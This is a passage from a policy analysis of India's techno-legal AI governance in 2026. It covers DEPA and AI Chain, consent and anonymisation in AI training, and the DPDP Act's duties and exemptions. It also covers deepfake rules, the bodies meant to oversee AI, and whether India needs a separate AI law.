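iSPIRT says it conceived DEPA in 2016. It also co-organised the roundtable behind the white paper and helped to prepare MeitY's Handbook. Sundaram, Vaswani and colleagues, in *Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for Training Machine Learning (ML) Models*, proposed the training design, and one of them, Sunu Engineer, also worked on iSPIRT's replies to its critics. The people who know DEPA best are therefore mostly the people promoting it. Their technical account is valuable, but there is little independent evidence to set beside it.

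OPSA's support is also more general than iSPIRT's plans. OPSA endorses building on DEPA and keeping audit trails, without committing to AI Chain or any particular clean room.

| Part of DEPA | State in December 2026 | Who backs it |
|---|---|---|
| Account Aggregator | In national use for financial data | The Reserve Bank licenses the aggregators |
| Private Inferencing | In commercial use between one bank and one company | iSPIRT |
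| DEPA Training | Demonstration code, with pilots planned | iSPIRT, and MeitY in a draft |
| AI Chain | Designed | iSPIRT |

### Can a log settle who is liable?

The public argument over these designs began before the white paper. On 6 January 2025 a MeitY sub-committee published a report on AI governance, which the Centre for Internet & Society describes as advocating a whole-of-government approach. Matthan reviewed the report on 15 January. By his own summary, he praised its light-touch supervision but feared that its reliance on principles from the Global North could stifle innovation. According to iSPIRT, he also doubted that technical tools could establish chains of liability among the companies involved in an AI system. The policy organisation RegHorizon (2025) objected to the report's "over-emphasis" on a techno-regulatory model.

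Matthan had already explained in *AI Liability* that liability for AI is hard to decide because AI is probabilistic, while the law is binary in application. A tumour model that correctly identifies 97 percent of cancers will miss some even if everyone involved has done their job, but a court still has to decide whether a particular patient gets compensation, and from whom.

iSPIRT's reply, that AI Chain would give the court a reliable record even if it can't assign liability itself, is a good answer to half of the objection. Today a patient might not even be able to find out which companies had a part in the model, and a shared log would tell her lawyer where to look.

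The log would weaken Matthan's doubt about tracing the parties, but not his doubt about allocating liability. iSPIRT claims that it would provide "causal traceability", but a record of who did what and when doesn't establish what caused an outcome. Suppose one hospital mislabelled 200 scans and the model later missed a patient's tumour. The log could show that those scans went into the model, but not whether the model would have found the tumour without them. Sharma himself writes that the opacity of AI models makes it difficult to trace how specific outcomes arise.

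iSPIRT's other concession to Matthan was about limiting data use in advance. Private Inferencing partly makes up for it, because the bank's clean room runs only approved code and keeps no data. The concession still applies to data that leaves the clean room or never enters one, including all the bank statements that lenders receive through the ordinary Account Aggregator system.

### Does consent protect people in AI training?

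The draft Handbook set off a second dispute. According to iSPIRT, the debate was about whether individual consent is enough to protect people whose data is used to train AI. iSPIRT says critics also argued that DEPA Training was not novel and would benefit institutions and model builders while overlooking those people.

iSPIRT replies that consent doesn't guarantee protection. People click "I agree" without reading, and a model trained on their messages may later reproduce a phone number or a medical detail word for word. Withdrawing consent does little if the developer can't remove the data's influence from the model. Together with the skewed stroke registry, these problems make a convincing case that consent is not sufficient.

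DEPA Training sometimes comes close to assuming, without justification, that consent is unnecessary. In one of iSPIRT's own examples, three drug companies pool their clinical trial data in a clean room. The patients had agreed to share data only with the company that ran their trial, and many can no longer be reached. iSPIRT presents the clean room as the way around this obstacle, but a patient could reasonably object that nobody asked her about the other two companies.

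iSPIRT accepts that organisations must get consent where the law requires it, so much depends on when it does. DEPA Training is meant for data from which the hospitals have removed identifying details. The DPDP Act doesn't apply to anonymised data but never defines anonymisation, according to LiveLaw's *Consent That Was Never Asked*. By contrast, the European Union's guidelines of July 2026 ask whether anyone could single out a person in the data, link that person's records across datasets or infer who they are.

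The Handbook warns that "simple anonymization won't work" because people can be re-identified, according to Business Standard. If so, the scans that enter the clean room may still be personal data, even if the model that comes out reveals almost nothing about any patient. The hospitals would then need consent or some other legal basis, which the clean room would not provide.

The reply about who benefits is the weakest. iSPIRT says that one person's data is worth almost nothing alone, but that Data Collaboratives could bargain for many people together and pass on royalties. However, in its own description of a Data Collaborative, the payments go to data providers, which would usually be hospitals or companies. iSPIRT adds that public infrastructure shouldn't impose a single business model, which may be wise but leaves payment to patients optional.

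iSPIRT does better on novelty. It grants that clean rooms existed already in Finland and in Britain's National Health Service, and claims only to have combined known parts into an open standard. Aadhaar didn't invent fingerprinting either. The combination will have to prove itself in the pilots.

### Does traceability become surveillance?

A government could use a log of who did what to every dataset to track what its citizens have been doing. iSPIRT replies that AI Chain need only record metadata, such as the time and the model version. Each service would also use a different identifier for the same person, so that two companies couldn't match their records. Aadhaar already offers something similar, a replaceable Virtual ID that people can give instead of their Aadhaar number.

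These measures protect against a company that sees only its own part of the log, but metadata can still be revealing. If the same identifier appears beside a chemotherapy-dosing model every three weeks, anyone who sees the pattern could guess the diagnosis without reading the prompts. iSPIRT cites the public logs that browsers use to check websites' security certificates as proof that a log can be open without exposing content. The comparison is not very reassuring, because AI Chain would record people rather than websites.

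Separate identifiers are also hard to reconcile with the purpose of the chain. iSPIRT's design links a person's ID to their data and their consent record so that an auditor can follow the data between organisations, which means somebody must be able to join the records. Sharma agrees that unrestricted access would be dangerous and calls for legal oversight, limits on how long organisations keep the logs, and penalties for misuse. The protection against the state therefore comes from law, which techno-legal design was supposed to reinforce. In a related criticism of the January 2025 report, RegHorizon warned that government control of a proposed technical secretariat could infringe privacy.

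The log's permanence adds to the problem, because an append-only log is designed to prevent deletion, even when the law requires a person's entries to be removed. The designers could store identifying details separately and delete those on request, but an investigator could then not connect the remaining entries to the person who was harmed.

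## Which laws does the proposal rely on, and who would carry it out?

Legislation must specify who may read such a log and how long anyone may keep it. OPSA proposes controls that would implement existing Indian law, and it does not propose any new statutes. The Independent Directors Databank sorts that law into baseline statutes, sector rules and voluntary standards.

### The existing law

The proposal relies on three baseline statutes. The Information Technology Act 2000 (IT Act) covers computer crime and determines when a platform is liable for what its users post. The criminal code of 2023, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, punishes cheating, forgery and defamation whether or not the offender used AI. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) governs digital personal data. Regulators add rules for their own sectors, including the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) for banks, the Securities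 and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) for financial markets and the Indian Council of Medical Research for health studies. There are also voluntary standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A firm can be certified under it, but the auditor examines the firm's procedures and doesn't establish whether a particular model is fair.

OPSA complains that most of this law takes effect only after someone has suffered harm. Recent deepfake cases support this. Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for privacy professionals, reports that on 5 August 2026 the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove fabricated material linking a cabinet minister, Nitin Gadkari, to wrongdoing over a fuel programme. The court asked why victims had to sue before platforms would deal with clear abuse. Four weeks later, Nadkarni reports, it had to direct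 the platform X to comply. Most people, unlike a cabinet minister, can't afford to go back to court.

The complaint is less fair to the financial regulators. In June 2026 RBI published draft guidance on the risks of relying on models. The guidance covers AI systems and models that a bank buys from others, as Nadkarni describes. RBI also gave banks until the end of that month to submit board-approved assessments of their readiness for cyber risks from the most advanced AI. In August a senior SEBI official told company boards that they should be able to explain where a human reviews an AI system's work and who is accountable when it fails. The telecom regulator followed with draft AI guidelines in October.

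Amended rules under the IT Act also take a techno-legal approach, and they are binding. They took effect on 20 February 2026, four weeks after the white paper was published. Platforms that let people make or share realistic synthetic content must use technical measures against unlawful material. They must also label synthetic content through metadata or other identifiers, according to AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026). A platform that ignores the rules risks losing its protection from liability for users' posts.

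MeitY has since proposed labels that stay visible throughout a video and permanent metadata identifying the tool that made it. Nadkarni reports that press bodies demanded that the ministry withdraw the draft amendments, and that a digital rights group warned of censorship. The Gadkari orders came more than five months after the February rules took effect, so even a legal duty to use technical controls doesn't ensure that the controls work.

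### How the DPDP Act matches the controls

OPSA's controls correspond most closely to the duties in the DPDP Act.

| Duty under the Act | Control that would carry it out | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the data and purpose (section 5) | A notice linked to each consent record | Whether the notice must mention AI |
| Consent (section 6) | A check for a valid record before release | Whether older consent covers training a model |
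| Accurate data for decisions (section 8(3)) | Tests for missing or inconsistent entries | Nothing here covers errors by the model itself |
| Security (section 8(5)) | Encryption, access controls, clean rooms | What is "reasonable" for a trained model |
| Erasure (sections 8(7) and 12) | Deletion and machine unlearning | Whether the model must change too |

The law matches the proposal most closely on security, because the Rules that MeitY issued under the Act in November 2025 name specific techniques, such as encryption, masking and access logs. The Act's highest fine, 2.5 billion rupees, is for failing to take reasonable security safeguards.

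Erasure is harder because the Act was written with databases in mind and has no provision on models already trained on a record. The Rules also require organisations to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year for certain official purposes, so an organisation whose software deletes everything on request could break the law.

In August 2026, startups raised both old data and AI training with S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant. He stressed that the framework is based on principles and urged them to start work. This approach lets engineers choose how to comply, but startups still have to guess whether the Data Protection Board, which will enforce the Act, would accept their choices.

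### What the Act leaves out

In *Rules expand India's data privacy law, but slowly*, Greenleaf calls the Act "government and business friendly" and says it gives citizens minimal but still significant rights. The Act's exemptions matter a great deal for AI.

The central government can exempt any state body from the Act on grounds such as national security or public order. Section 17(4) also exempts all state bodies from the duty to erase data, whether or not security is involved. The department in the welfare example could therefore refuse an applicant's request for erasure, and any unlearning would be voluntary, but a bank could not use this exemption.

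The Act's rights to see and correct personal data apply to processing based on consent. A household may have neither right if the department uses its records under the separate provision for state benefits. OPSA wants specific protections for AI subjects in welfare schemes, but the Act offers little basis for them.

The Act exempts research if it follows prescribed standards and nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person. Suppose a university trains an eligibility model purely for a study, and two years later the welfare department starts using it to decide who gets paid. The training met the condition when it took place, but the Act doesn't make clear whether the exemption still applies.

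The Act also does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. Its example is a blogger who reveals personal details on social media. Under this Act, a developer can train on her posts without asking her. The exemption would not apply if a friend posted the same details, but a developer who uses a program to collect millions of pages usually can't tell who had the right to publish what. A consent check would not help, because there is no consent record to find.

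The DPDP Act's largest omission is protection from automated decisions. The European Union's data protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made by software alone. The DPDP Act has no equivalent, and no right to an explanation or a human review. Section 8(3) requires accurate data, but the model can still wrongly refuse a household whose income and size are recorded correctly. Companies that the government designates as "significant" will have to assess their data processing every year and check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights. This may prevent some errors, but it doesn't give the household a way to appeal.

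### When the duties begin

The Rules come into force in three stages:

- **13 November 2025:** definitions and the provisions that set up the Data Protection Board, according to Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force*.
- **13 November 2026:** registration of consent managers.
- **13 May 2027:** individuals' rights, the main duties of organisations, and the Board's inquiries and penalties, according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026).

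So none of the duties in the table were in force when OPSA published the white paper, and none are in force in December 2026. Krishnan has ruled out an extension, though constitutional challenges to the framework are pending in the Supreme Court, according to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva.

A consent manager must act on the individual's behalf and cannot see the data itself, according to ELP's *Consent Manager under the DPDP Act* (2026). Applicants need a net worth of at least 20 million rupees and the approval of the Data Protection Board. MeitY advertised for a chairperson and four members in May but had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, so the Board still had no members, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Rijo (2026) notes in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net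 worth floor* that the portal was nevertheless open for applications.

This delay matters to OPSA's plan. From the first day, software can block the release of data without a consent record, but only the Board can rule on whether a disputed record met the legal standard.

### What legal force does a technical control have?

A technical control has no legal force unless a statute, a regulator's order or a contract requires it. A firm can legally skip a voluntary bias test, and one that passes may still be discriminating unlawfully. Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. India has no comparable rule for OPSA's checks, so a firm could pay for all of them and gain no legal protection.

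Controls can still matter indirectly. If someone disputes their consent, the DPDP Act requires the company to prove that it gave notice and obtained consent, and a signed consent record would help it do so. India's 2023 evidence law lets courts admit electronic records that have the required certificate, but the judge decides how much they prove. A government department could also write a control into a purchasing contract, and RBI could require every bank to use one.

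Vaishnaw told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that India needed deepfake detectors accurate enough to stand up in court, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Vaishnaw says AI regulation must follow techno-legal approach* (2026). Three months earlier, he had praised a detector that was over 90 percent accurate from IIT Jodhpur, an engineering institute, according to NDTV's *India will have deepfake regulations very soon* (2025).

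If a detector is right 90 percent of the time on both real and fake videos, and a platform runs it on 10,000 videos, 100 of them fake, it will flag 90 fake videos and 990 genuine ones. Only one in twelve flagged videos is then fake. That is accurate enough to decide which videos a person should review first, but a court would need much stronger evidence.

### Models trained abroad

OPSA wants AI systems to stay aligned with Indian law whether they come from Indian firms or from abroad, according to Next IAS. Vision IAS lists cross-border alignment among the challenges.

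The DPDP Act applies outside India when an organisation handles personal data in connection with offering goods or services to people in India. A foreign company that runs a chatbot for customers in India will therefore have to follow the Act when it stores their conversations. It is less clear whether the Act covers model training the company finished before entering the Indian market.

Copyright law has so far been of little use in restricting AI training. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI an interim order against OpenAI. The court's preliminary finding was that storing ANI's work to train language models was fair dealing, which the Copyright Act permits.

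The remaining point at which India can regulate a model is when someone in the country starts using it. The Reserve Bank of India can't easily inspect a training run in California, but it can tell an Indian bank what to find out about the model before relying on it. Its draft guidance on third-party models takes this approach, which is probably the most practical one available. It works less well when a small lender with no bargaining power buys from a large American laboratory.

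It also doesn't reach people who use a foreign chatbot directly. Much of their protection depends on whether the chatbot counts as an "intermediary" under the IT Act, because intermediaries that follow the rules are not liable for users' content. Nadkarni reports that when a member of Parliament asked about this in 2026, the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that it depends on the service and on what the AI system does. Developers can't build a compliance check around that answer, although it is legally careful.

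### Who would run the system?

OPSA proposes a coordinating group called the AI Governance Group (AIGG), which a Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) would advise. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* had already given both bodies strategic oversight and assigned technical validation and safety research to the AI Safety Institute.

In April 2026 MeitY set up a different coordinating body.

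| Function | OPSA's proposal | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | AIGG, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser | AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), chaired by the IT minister |
| Expert advice | TPEC | Set up in April, chaired by the MeitY secretary |
| Testing and research | AI Safety Institute | In existence as a network of institutions |
| Incident reports | National database | No launch in the July progress figures |

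The Principal Scientific Adviser is an ordinary member of AIGEG, alongside the chief economic adviser, several senior civil servants and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat. The group's mandate extends beyond governance to assessing the effect of AI on jobs, planning a decade of deployment, and sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", according to Nadkarni.

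The change makes the group more powerful, because a minister can get other ministries to act, which a scientific adviser often can't. But Vaishnaw is also responsible for promoting the AI industry, and a group that plans deployment may be reluctant to put many uses in the "defer" category.

AIGEG includes no sector regulators. RBI, SEBI, the telecom and competition regulators and the Data Protection Board are not members, and none of them was among the known participants in OPSA's December 2025 roundtable. One reason to leave them out is that a regulator on a minister's committee may look less independent. But without them, AIGEG has no obvious way to settle whether an automated check counts as compliance.

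TPEC includes three industry associations, as well as academics such as Balaraman Ravindran, who co-moderated that roundtable. None of the members Nadkarni names represents consumers or AI subjects.

Vaishnaw describes the AI Safety Institute as a virtual network, according to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*. A network can draw on specialists across the country, but no AI law requires a company to give the institute a model to test. In July 2026 the government reported that it was supporting 13 responsible AI projects, on subjects including bias, privacy and deepfake detection.

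The incident database is further behind. The government's July figures, as Nadkarni summarises them, cover research projects, fellowships and laboratories but no incident database. Even after the database launches, companies may hesitate to report, because a candid account of a failure could help a claimant or regulator build a case against them. Those who report in good faith would probably need legal protection, which an advisory office can't grant.

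### Does India need a separate AI law?

On 19 December 2025, three days before the roundtable, the government told the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a single law to cover AI at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). OPSA took the same position in January.

The ministry then changed its position. In June 2026 Vaishnaw said "there is a requirement for a new law" because AI had changed the world so much since the IT Act of 2000, according to exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook*. On 9 July Krishnan said the government would consult interested groups and begin drafting.

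Vaishnaw has not abandoned the techno-legal idea. On 8 October, when he promised a consultation paper, he argued that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry should be mainly responsible for tackling AI's risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said that those risks now warranted a law.

Vaishnaw has said that many countries treat AI safety as a legal problem and believe that a law will solve it. The argument for a lighter approach is reasonable, because banning malicious deepfakes doesn't provide a way to detect them. Existing law is also more adaptable than its critics sometimes suggest. In July 2026 the Supreme Court set aside two tribunals' orders, without needing an AI statute, because the orders relied on precedents that an AI system had invented.

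This is a good argument against relying on law alone, but it doesn't show that voluntary controls are enough. A lender that pays for bias tests has higher costs than a competitor that skips them. Pavan Duggal, who chaired a summit on AI law in June 2026, called for a comprehensive statute to replace fragmented regulation, according to The Week (2026). Another speaker wanted safeguards built into the architecture of AI systems, which is close to OPSA's position.

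Businesses may benefit less from the absence of a law than the government assumed. Nadkarni reports that in a 2026 survey by the software company Autodesk, half of the Indian organisations named regulatory uncertainty as the biggest barrier to expanding their use of AI. This is weak evidence for a statute, though, because firms might be just as uncertain if the government kept promising one.

A short law could fill gaps in OPSA's controls by giving approved checks a defined legal effect, requiring human review of important automated decisions, and protecting companies that report incidents. It would not need to prescribe a particular encryption method or fairness measure, which would soon go out of date. The government has not indicated whether it wants such a law, a broader one, or a revision of the IT Act, and the consultation paper that might clarify this is overdue.
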